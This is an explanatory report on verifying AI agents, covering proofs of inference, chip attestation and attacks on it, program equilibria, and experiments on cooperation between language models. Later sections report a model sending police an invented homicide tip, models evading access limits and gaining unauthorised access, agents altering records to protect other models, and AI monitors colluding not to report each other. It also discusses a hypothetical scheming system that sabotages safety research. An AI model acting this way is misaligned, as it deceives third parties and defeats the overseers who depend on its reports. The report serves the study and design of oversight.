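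Proving only a sample of the work takes less computation than proving all of it. In Lim and Yong's scheme, the provider commits to the values between all 163 parts of a run, then proves the first part, the last part and three random ones from the 161 in between. If one of those 161 parts is faulty, an audit has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of picking it. If the fault recurs in every run, 37 independent audits give a 50% chance of catching it and 160 give 95%. The provider must commit before it learns which parts the auditor will pick, or it can keep trying new commitments until the sample misses the fault.

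*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even lighter method, which follows a random path through the model's calculations. Committing to a run of a 7-billion-weight model took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. Allen and colleagues consider methods of this type strong against a provider that runs a different model, but not yet against one that fabricates the whole record of a run.

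As Lim and Yong point out, a commitment also binds particular weights, not a marketing name. Someone still has to establish that the committed weights are those of the model the airline advertises.

### A signed report from the chip

Attestation avoids the cost of a proof by relying on a chip that can isolate a program from the owner of the machine. The details vary between products, but the steps are roughly these:

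1. *Certify the chip.* The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. *Measure the program.* The machine hashes each piece of software as it loads it and combines the hashes in order: mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, H(piece *i*)). The last value is the measurement, which changes if anyone alters, adds or reorders a piece.
3. *Ask.* The user's agent sends a fresh random number, so that the airline cannot reuse an old report.
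4. *Report.* The isolated program creates its own signing key. The chip signs a report with the measurement, the random number and a hash of the program's public key.
5. *Check.* The user's agent checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
6. *Sign messages.* The program signs its quotes with the key from the report, which ties each quote to the measured program.

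The measurement has to cover the weights and the agent's instructions. If the program loads them later from an unmeasured file, the report is the same whichever model is running. Someone, such as an auditor who has examined the software, also has to publish the expected measurement.

The measurement can also control access. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a sketch in June 2025 in which a server gives keys only to machines with the right measurement. A machine with altered software then cannot decrypt what it needs to run.

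A program in an isolated area runs at nearly normal speed, and Allen and colleagues call the approach highly efficient. But Song notes that customers have to trust the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks. They also need chips that support the feature, and Song says Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium do not.

### Attacks with physical access

In autumn 2025, three teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections with cheap equipment:

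| Attack and researchers | Products affected | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | About $50 |
| WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue University) | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory, and through them Nvidia's protected mode for graphics chips | Under $1,000 |

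SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are the manufacturers' names for the isolation features of their server processors. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that Intel machines use for attestation. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for a program that never ran in protected hardware, and the report will pass the usual checks.

Intel and AMD replied that these features are not designed to withstand physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. According to noze, Nvidia's whitepaper on the H100 chip's protected mode also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

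That answer is reasonable when a company rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers or other tenants. It is much weaker for agents that distrust each other, because the airline may own the server whose reports the buyer relies on. The buyer can ask for the server to be kept in an independent company's data centre, and for that company to confirm which chip is in it. Otherwise, an airline that had extracted the key from one chip could sign false reports somewhere else. This arrangement requires the buyer to trust the data centre company as well as the chip's manufacturer.

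The reports also depend on ordinary digital signatures. Intel's signatures use a 256-bit elliptic curve, the type that Valsorda suspects AI systems have broken or badly weakened, so a buyer should ask when Intel will replace it.

### Choosing between them

| | Extra cost | Size of model | Whom the recipient has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | One more reading of each text checked | Any model that the checker can run; 30 billion weights in Karvonen and colleagues' tests | A checker with the weights and the full input |
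| Zero-knowledge proof | About 40 to 95 times the ordinary running time for the November 2026 systems | 401 billion weights for one token, 32.5 billion for a whole reply | Nobody for the computation itself, if the cryptography and software are sound |
| Attestation | Small | Any model that runs on supported chips | The chip's manufacturer and everyone with physical access to the machine |

For an open model, spot checks by re-execution are cheap and catch routine substitution. For a closed model, attestation is the only one of the three methods practical for every message today, preferably on a machine that the sender cannot reach. Proofs are worth their cost when a lot of money depends on a single answer, or when there is no data centre or checker that all parties accept. They will probably spread to smaller transactions if costs keep falling as they did in 2026.

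### A known program can still mislead

All three methods can link an answer to a particular model and input. Whether the model is honest depends on how it behaves, which nobody can yet determine by inspecting its billions of weights. Singh argued in 1999 that even complete knowledge of how an agent is built is not enough to establish what it believes. In practice, people learn about a model by testing it, and they can use proof of which model is running to confirm that their tests apply to the agent they are dealing with.

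Tests cannot rule out lying, though. Suppose an auditor gives a booking model 3,000 randomly chosen requests and finds no lies. If the model lied in one case out of 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%, but a rate just below that would still produce nearly 1,000 lies in a million messages. The estimate also applies only to requests like those in the test. A model that lies only when a sale is worth 50,000 euros, or only when it does not recognise a test, could pass every time.

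False input is harder to notice, because even an honest model will pass it on. If the airline's software wrongly reports that there are no economy seats left, the model will repeat the error, and a proof of that run will still be valid. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool results from what the proofs cover. Even if the inventory system signed its replies, they could still be false.

Evidence about one run also doesn't show what happened in other runs. If a model refuses a refund in 5% of its answers, an airline that runs it 50 times with different seeds has a 92% chance of getting at least one refusal. It can send that answer with a genuine proof and discard the rest. Letting the user choose the seed prevents this, provided the airline cannot vary the hidden instructions instead. But the airline could still run a second copy of the same model elsewhere, with instructions to agree on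 fares with a competitor. To rule that out, someone would have to account for every computer that could run the copy.

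## Whether binding promises lead AI agents to cooperate

Knowing which program another agent runs is most useful when the program contains the promise. If a booking agent promises to share information, the promise is more credible when the other side can read the code that will do the sharing and nobody can swap that code afterwards. Game theorists have worked out when such promises should lead self-interested agents to cooperate, and researchers have begun to test this on language models.

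### The Prisoner's Dilemma in numbers

Suppose that the agents of two travel agencies, A and B, can each send the other a list of seats that customers have just cancelled. Compiling the list costs the sender 1 point, and the list is worth 2 points to the recipient. Each agent starts with 1 point. Sending the list counts as cooperating and withholding it as defecting. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used to compare ways of getting language models to cooperate:

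| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A defects | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A earns one more point by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 3 instead of 2, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true of B, so two self-interested agents both defect and get 1 point each, although both could have had 2 by cooperating.

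Talking beforehand does not help. Suppose A announces that it will send its list. If B believes this, it expects 3 points from defecting and 2 from cooperating. If B does not believe it, it expects 1 from defecting and 0 from cooperating. B should defect in both cases. B also learns nothing from the announcement, because A wants B to cooperate whatever A plans to do. Signing the announcement helps only if someone penalizes A by more than 1 point for breaking its word.

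If A bound itself to cooperate before B chose, B would defect, taking 3 points and leaving A with none. A needs a conditional promise to cooperate if and only if B does. Dafoe and colleagues note that conditional promises are usually much harder to construct than unconditional ones, because they tie an agent to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, found a way to make such a promise. Each player writes a program and hands it to a computer, which runs both programs and lets each one read the other's text. Suppose both players hand in this program:

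1. Compare the other program's text with this one.
2. If they are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

Both programs cooperate, and each player earns 2. If B submits anything else, the texts differ, so A's program defects and B earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium. It sustains cooperation in a single round, where players have no later chance to punish a defector. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out that the same program already appears in works from 1984, 1988 and 1998.

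The promise is binding because A's program reads the same program that acts for B. If B could replace that program after A's program had read it, the promise would no longer be binding.

Programs that read each other make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it. If A submits a program that always defects, B cannot earn more than 1 whatever it submits, so it is also an equilibrium for both to submit such programs.

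### Programs that do not match exactly

Comparing program texts is brittle. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two slightly different versions of the program will defect on each other. A single extra space is enough to cause this. Two companies that build their booking agents separately would not produce identical programs.

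One fix is for the program to search for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed this approach, and later authors limited the length of the proofs the program can search for.

Two programs that each cooperate if they find a proof that the other will cooperate can both end up cooperating, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this from the programs' texts,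 so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate. If the programs' limit on proof length is generous enough, both find this proof and cooperate.

Programs do not need to have the same text to cooperate, but their default actions matter. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when a program that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation meets one that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. The two programs are the same except that cooperation and defection are swapped, so they must choose opposite actions. The first never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect. The second, more trusting program therefore cooperates and gets 0, while the first gets 3.

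The main difficulty for AI agents is that it may be impossible to prove much about a large neural network. Cooper and colleagues therefore prefer programs that run each other rather than prove things about each other. Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simple program of this kind in *Robust program equilibrium*. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs the other program to find out how that program would act against it, and then does the same.

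If two of these programs meet, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on, until one of them cooperates straight away. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, the chain is 20 programs long on average. Each earlier program then cooperates because the one it ran did. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A program that always defects gains little against one of these programs, earning 3 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, or 1.10 on average.

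With three players, each program would have to run two others, which would each run two more, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go.

Running a neural network is much easier than proving things about it, but A needs the weights and instructions of B's agent to run it. B's agent must also be unable to tell a simulation from a real interaction, or it could cooperate when simulated and defect otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other observes, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Proof of which program is running therefore matters for promises as well as for reports.

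### How accurate the reading has to be

Suppose that A and B each use an agent that reads the other and cooperates if it concludes that the other will too. If a defector is lucky, the reader mistakes it for a cooperator. Let *e* be the probability of this mistake. The defector then earns 3 with probability *e* and 1 otherwise:

3*e* + 1(1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*

If the agents always recognise genuine cooperators, a cooperator earns 2. Cooperating is therefore better when 1 + 2*e* < 2, or *e* < 1/2, so an agent only needs to catch defectors slightly more than half the time.

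Readers can also mistake a cooperator for a defector. Suppose each agent makes this mistake 10% of the time, independently of the other:

| A's reading of B | B's reading of A | Probability | A earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.81 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.09 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.09 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.01 | 1 |

A cooperator now earns 1.62 + 0.27 + 0 + 0.01 = 1.90 on average, and the threshold for *e* falls to 0.45. In general, if agents mistake cooperators for defectors with probability *f*, a cooperator earns 2 − *f*, and cooperation holds as long as

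2*e* + *f* < 1

Missing a defector therefore does twice as much harm as suspecting a cooperator.

These thresholds are lenient because the temptation to defect in this game is small. If defecting against a cooperator scored 11 points instead of 3, a defector would average 1 + 10*e* points, and *e* would have to be below 10% even with no false suspicions. An agent may read others well enough to swap seat lists but not well enough for a contract worth a hundred times as much.

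The relevant *e* is also the reader's error rate on the program a defector would choose. A dishonest agency could write a thousand programs, test them all on its own copy of the reader, and submit the one it misjudges most often. A reader's accuracy on ordinary programs is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on that one.

Duclaux and colleagues studied a range of programs that could read each other only imperfectly. Each program received a list of programs the other might be, with a probability for each, instead of the other's text. It cooperated if the programs it would cooperate with had a high enough total probability. The more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation was possible in equilibrium, with narrow exceptions.

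They also simulated a population of eight kinds of program that could read each other's full text, in which the kinds that earned more became more common. Every population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. This result assumes one answer to an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. Under the other answer, 95.9% of the populations end in full cooperation.

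### Language models with contracts and mediators

In *CoopEval*, language models had to make such choices themselves. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They told every model to maximise its own points. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three related games:

- **Traveller's Dilemma.** Two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other.
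- **Trust Game.** One player decides whether to entrust more money to another, who decides whether to share the returns.
- **Public Goods Game.** Three players decide whether to pay into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally.

The models played each game as it was and with several mechanisms that could make cooperation worthwhile:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and again, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
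- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see how the new partner behaved recently. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its rules in advance. For example, it might cooperate on behalf of both players if both use it, but defect on behalf of a player who uses it alone.
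- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma by requiring a defector to give a cooperator 2 points, so that each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. If B cooperates, A earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

The models had to design the contracts and mediators themselves. Each player proposed one, all players voted, and the winning proposal took effect if the players accepted it. Each model made more than 8,500 decisions across all the games.

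Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, cooperated in about half of its choices, and less often in the Public Goods Game. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average, where 0% means the payoff if everyone defects and 100% the payoff if everyone cooperates:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust Game | Public Goods Game | All four |
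|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% |

Contracts and mediation worked best overall. The advantage of contracts was largest in the Public Goods Game, where each player faces two others at once. One good proposal was often enough because the other players usually voted for it and accepted it. Mediation was less effective than it could have been because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often did not use the mediator, even when doing so would have raised their payoffs.

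Repetition produced much less cooperation when partners kept changing, as in the reputation games. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of the four mechanisms, so the difference comes from how the models played. When partners changed, the models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history at all. More information about the past made things worse. This suggests a risk for public reputation records, because even accurate ratings are of little use if agents respond badly to them.

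Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most. Without a mechanism, the gain from cooperation fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition it rose to 99%, and with mediation or contracts to almost exactly 100%. So competition between models makes cooperation more likely when promises are binding and less likely otherwise. The simulation did not cover the reputation games.

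These results come from models choosing actions through test software in small, clearly explained games. Each pairing had only three runs, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one pairing. Newer models may design better contracts. The finding that self-interested models defect without a mechanism is likely to hold for longer, because defecting is the correct answer to the question they were asked in these games.

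### Language models that read each other's code

Contracts and mediators rely on an outside party. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested a setup closer to Tennenholtz's idea, in which language models write programs and read each other's code.

The researchers first tested how well models understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models to predict from the code whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they removed comments and revealing strategy names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

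If an agent made both kinds of mistake 12% of the time, 2*e* + *f* would be 0.36, well below the limit of 1. A defector would earn 1.24 and a cooperator 1.88. But the 88% score does not separate the two kinds of mistake, and nobody wrote the 239 strategies to fool a language model.

In the second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that played against each other. After every ten-round match, each agent saw the other's code and the results, and could rewrite its own program. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to use deception where it helped, and some simply to maximise their payoff. The programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour.

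The deceptive agents tried to exploit others more often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but this gained them little. They and the purely self-interested agents took only moderate advantage of the cooperative ones.

Selection did not always favour cooperation, however. In simulated populations where more successful types spread, purely self-interested agents took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on the starting mixture.

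The experiment is weak evidence that reading code leads to cooperation, because each match lasted ten rounds and tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without reading any code. The agents moved towards strategies like tit for tat, and their programs inspected the other program much less after the first match. A single-round game with real money at stake would be a better test of program equilibrium.

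### What happens when enforcement is imperfect

Enforcement was perfect and free in both experiments. In *CoopEval*, the software had an accurate record of every player's actions and transferred the points without a fee. In the code experiment, the programs that the agents read were guaranteed to be the ones that ran. Real commitment devices don't guarantee either condition. A smart contract depends on an oracle, an outside data source, to report what happened, and proving which program ran costs money.

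The contract under which a defector pays a cooperator 2 points may detect a defection only with probability *q*. A defector then earns 3 − 2*q* on average against a cooperator, so the contract deters defection only if *q* is above one half. Raising the payment to 10 points lowers this threshold to one tenth. But each agent then has to deposit 10 points to gain 1, and an honest agent loses 10 if the oracle wrongly reports that it defected.

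The device also has to cost less than the cooperation is worth. Each agent gains 1 point by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If a point is worth 5 cents, a proof at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents costs more than the agent gains from that move. For a deal worth 50 euros to each side, the cost of the same proof is negligible. Binding promises between agents are therefore likely to appear first in fairly large deals, or in long relationships where one device covers many small deals.

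### Unfair contracts and the advantage of committing first

A binding promise can make both sides better off and still be very unfair. Suppose A publishes a binding offer to send its list only if B signs a contract to send its own list and pay A 0.9 points. B earns 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 if it signs and 1 if it refuses, so a self-interested B signs. A then earns 2.9 and gets 95% of the joint gain.

Programs can produce unequal results even without payments. Tennenholtz proved that any achievable set of payoffs can be a program equilibrium if each player gets at least what it could secure when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1 point. For example, A's program could cooperate 55% of the time if B's program always cooperates, and always defect if it doesn't. With B's program always cooperating, B would average 1.10 points and A 2.45.

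The advantage goes to whoever binds itself first and makes sure the other side knows. If B had published the same offer before A, B would have had the 2.9 points. If both publish at the same moment, each is bound to wait for the other's signature, and both end up with 1. Agents that can bind themselves within milliseconds therefore have a reason to do so before reading what the other side wants, which makes such clashes more likely. Dafoe and colleagues observe that a large firm can shift everyone else's expectations by moving first, for example by adopting a technical standard. A big airline's agent would probably have the same advantage over a small agency's.

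Agents can reduce this advantage by submitting sealed proposals at the same time and then voting on them, though this does not guarantee a fair result. In the Public Goods Game with contracts in *CoopEval*, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point each player gets if everyone defects. Qwen3-30B earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets if everyone cooperates fully. The margins of error are large, at 0.62 and 0.29 points, so the gap may partly be chance, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. A company should give its agent a minimum acceptable share before the agent negotiates, because the contract will bind the company as well as the other side.

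Agents can also use binding promises against people outside the deal. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's lower price. If every airline makes this promise, cutting a fare wins no passengers because the others immediately match it. They all then do best to charge the monopoly price, even though the promise sounds good for customers.

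Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned about such collusion. Some safety methods have one AI system check another's work and report any problems. If both systems would prefer that neither report the other, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which people want them to defect by reporting. Letting the two systems read each other's code could help them keep a promise not to report, so whoever sets up the checks may want to limit what each system can learn about the other.

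## Communication between AI systems and people

AI systems that check one another eventually have to report to a person, who reads what they wrote, or a summary of it, and then approves a purchase, pays a refund or shuts a system down. AI systems also rely on what people tell them about their task, their surroundings and what will happen afterwards, and they usually have few ways to check it.

### Linking a user's answers to an agent's actions

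An ordinary log may record only "payment executed, 210 euros". Kühlewind and Birkholz object that such a line does not connect the payment to anything the user asked for or approved. Suppose the user in the flight case had set a limit of 200 euros. The same line would appear in the log after any of these events:

- The agent asked whether it could spend 210 euros, and the user agreed.
- The agent asked, the user refused, and the agent bought the ticket anyway.
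- The agent never asked.

The user has no claim in the first case but a good one in the other two. An auditor needs a record of the question and the answer, linked to the payment, to tell the cases apart. The draft's interaction records include refusals as well as approvals, so they would also expose an agent that asks four times in different wordings until a tired user says yes. That exchange would look like an ordinary purchase in a log that recorded only approvals.

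The times in the records also matter. In one of the draft's sample records, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00 and lists permission to write to the calendar as already in force. In another sample with the same trace number, the user grants that permission at 10:02. The samples are only illustrations, but in a real case the two records together would suggest to an auditor that the agent acted two minutes before it had permission, while the first record alone would show nothing wrong.

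### Messages that people can read

Agents mostly write to each other in ordinary language, but they could use something shorter, such as a private code or lists of numbers taken from inside a model. Signatures, hashes and logs work equally well on any of these, so a log could prove which numbers an agent sent even if no one knew what they meant.

An arbitrator can understand the message "economy, refundable until Thursday" without help. If the message is instead 4,000 numbers, the arbitrator needs the same version of the model that produced them and a program that translates them into words. The company may have retired the model by the time of the dispute, and either side can dispute the translation. A compressed format may save time and money on every message, but people have to trust the translation program whenever they read one.

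Ordinary language can be ambiguous. For example, "refundable until Thursday" may or may not include Thursday. A sensible compromise is to put the price, class and deadline in fields with published definitions, and to agree beforehand whether the fields or the text prevail if they differ. Even then, a complete transcript may not show everything that was communicated.

### A false tip to the police

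Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models acting on real websites in ways nobody intended. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description.

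The model sent the tip on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic notified them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the two-month delay (81 days by these dates) in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

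The police website had an accurate record of the tip throughout, but no one both read it and understood what it meant. An append-only log would not have helped, because it would only have preserved the same record. The spam filter kept the tip away from detectives, but it also made people less likely to notice that a machine was inventing witness statements.

Other cases in Anthropic's report would be harder to spot in a log. Some models got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and others used link-shortening services to evade limits in the tool that fetched web pages. The agent completes its task in such cases, so a record of the result alone looks normal. An auditor also has to see the restriction and the failed attempts.

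Anthropic considers the impact of these cases minimal. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one new safeguard, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It probably would not have stopped the false tip, because that model was meant to have web access.

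### AI systems that read logs for people

Companies cannot solve this by having people read everything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier and more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff discovered this in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The missed set contained the fourth case, from January.

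Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the 9.2 million and about 4,000 years to read all 481 million.

When an AI system reads logs on someone's behalf, that person relies on a longer chain:

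1. The transcript shows what happened.
2. The search passes on the transcripts that matter.
3. The reading model notices what is important in them.
4. Its summary includes what the person needs to know.
5. The person reads the summary and acts on it.

In this chain, cryptography mainly helps establish where a summary came from. A hash can tie the summary to a particular transcript, and a proof of inference can show which model wrote the summary and from what input. Neither shows that the summary is fair. If steps 2, 3 and 4 each succeed independently 95% of the time, an important event reaches the person in about 86% of cases.

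A model that reads a transcript and the model that wrote it may not fail independently, especially if they are closely related. In case studies of misbehaving agents, Anthropic describes agents that alter records or mislabel a transcript, and gives protecting another model as one possible motive. A transcript can also contain planted instructions for any AI reader to treat it as routine. Using a reader from a different developer reduces the risk that comes from related models, but the same planted instructions might still mislead both readers.

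A company can measure how much its AI reader misses by hiding known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the reader finds. Anthropic's wide scan included an accidental test of this kind, and it found all four known incidents again. This is mildly reassuring, but a scan that missed 40% of such incidents would still have a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of finding all four. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble any incident not yet found.

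An accurate summary can still leave out what a particular reader cares about. Anthropic reported in September that the wide scan had found no other cases of similar or worse severity. That is consistent with the false tip from July, which Anthropic rates as much less severe than the break-ins, but the police would presumably still have wanted to hear about the tip. A summary should state what its author was looking for and cite the entries behind each claim, so that readers with other concerns can check them.

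### What EU law requires and presumes

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The system's supplier and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A flight-booking agent probably falls into neither group.

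The Act does not require an append-only log or an independent witness, so a company could comply by using a database it can edit. Organisations that use high-risk systems must monitor them and assign competent people to oversee them, but the Act does not specify how much of the log those people must read.

A separate EU regulation, on electronic identification and trust services, covers the use of ledgers as evidence. Courts presume that the entries in a "qualified" ledger are in the correct chronological order and that nobody has changed them. To qualify, a ledger must establish where its entries come from and make later changes immediately detectable, and one or more supervised trust service providers must create and manage it. A public blockchain run by thousands of strangers is unlikely to meet the requirement for supervised providers. Courts cannot reject an unqualified ledger merely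 because it is electronic or unqualified, but whoever relies on it has to show that it is reliable.

Suppose an airline's agent enters "no economy seats left" in a qualified ledger at 14:03, before the agency's order. In court, the agency would have to disprove the sequence of the entries or show that someone had altered them. The rule covers only sequence and integrity, so the agency would not have to overcome a presumption that the seats were gone.

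### Why an AI system might need to trust people

The four break-ins also show what can happen when people misinform an AI system. In each test, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Nobody meant to deceive the model, but developers also place models in invented situations on purpose to see how they behave. A model therefore has reason to doubt what people tell it, even when they are sincere.

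This becomes a problem if people want to make a deal with an AI system. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical system in 2028 that does most of a company's programming. The system hides aims its developers did not intend and quietly sabotages some safety research. It has almost no chance of taking control, and it expects to be replaced by a more capable system whose aims may differ from its own.

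Both sides could gain from a deal. The system would reveal its hidden aims, stop the sabotage and report the security holes it knows about. In exchange, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people have better tools for judging whether the system kept its word.

The system would therefore have to deliver years before it is paid. It would also take the greater risk in the negotiation, because the company keeps whatever it learns while the system by default forgets the conversation. Suppose that cooperating costs the system *c*, that it values the payment at *V*, and that it puts the probability of being paid at *p*. It gains by cooperating only if

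*pV* > *c*

At *p* = 0.2, the payment must be worth more than five times the cost. A company can make up for low credibility by offering more, but only to a point, because a very generous offer is harder to believe. Redwood Research calls the difficulty of making credible promises the central bottleneck.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that that problem is easier to solve than earlier writers thought, and that other problems deserve equal attention. People may not be able to check the AI system's promises either, and a single company has no authority to give away a share of humanity's future. The essay suggests starting with deals that both sides can verify and complete soon. For example, a system could point out its own past sabotage, which people can confirm at once.

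These proposals assume an AI system that has fairly stable aims and responds to such offers. Whether any current system fits that description is uncertain, but the proposals are meant to be ready in case a future one does.

### Promises written as programs

A promise may be more believable if people write it as a program that the AI system can read. Three hypothetical cases illustrate the idea:

| The AI system's concern | What people could provide | What it would still have to trust |
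|---|---|---|
| **Lifting restrictions.** The people who called its restrictions temporary will leave, and their successors may not care | A program that lists the conditions for lifting each restriction and raises a public alarm if they are met and nothing changes | That the company really runs this program and gives it true facts |
| **Provenance of information.** Researchers have trained models on invented documents, so anything it reads may be a test | A special channel in which every item carries signatures from the instrument that recorded it and from everyone who handled it | That the keys belong to those people and instruments |
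| **Equal treatment of copies.** It hears that all copies work under the same terms but cannot see the others | A published procedure for creating copies, with the instructions and information that each receives | That no copies exist outside the procedure |

The first looks the most useful. It replaces the goodwill of whoever is in charge with conditions that outsiders can also read, so breaking the promise would at least embarrass the company. But a program cannot make a company lift a restriction, and "the system has proved trustworthy" is much harder to write as a condition than "the ticket has arrived". The third has the same gap as a log with missing sales, because a hidden copy would not show up in the official procedure.

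A formal proof that the program follows its specification strengthens the kernel but not the context, because the specification may not capture what people promised. The software that checks the proof can also have bugs. The researcher Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search proof checkers for such bugs and found seven ways to make one of them, Rocq, accept a proof of a false statement.

### Promises through people who can sue

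Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, relies on contract law instead of code. An AI system cannot enforce a contract because it has no legal personality. The scheme, which goes back to a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil, works around this:

1. The AI system names several people whom it trusts to keep their word.
2. The company signs a contract with each of them. Each person publicly recommends that AI systems work for the company, and the company promises to pay that person if the system behaves as agreed and would spend the money acceptably.
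3. Each person promises the AI system to spend the money as it asks. No court would enforce this promise.
4. If the company does not pay, the people can sue, and they promise to spend any settlement in the same way.

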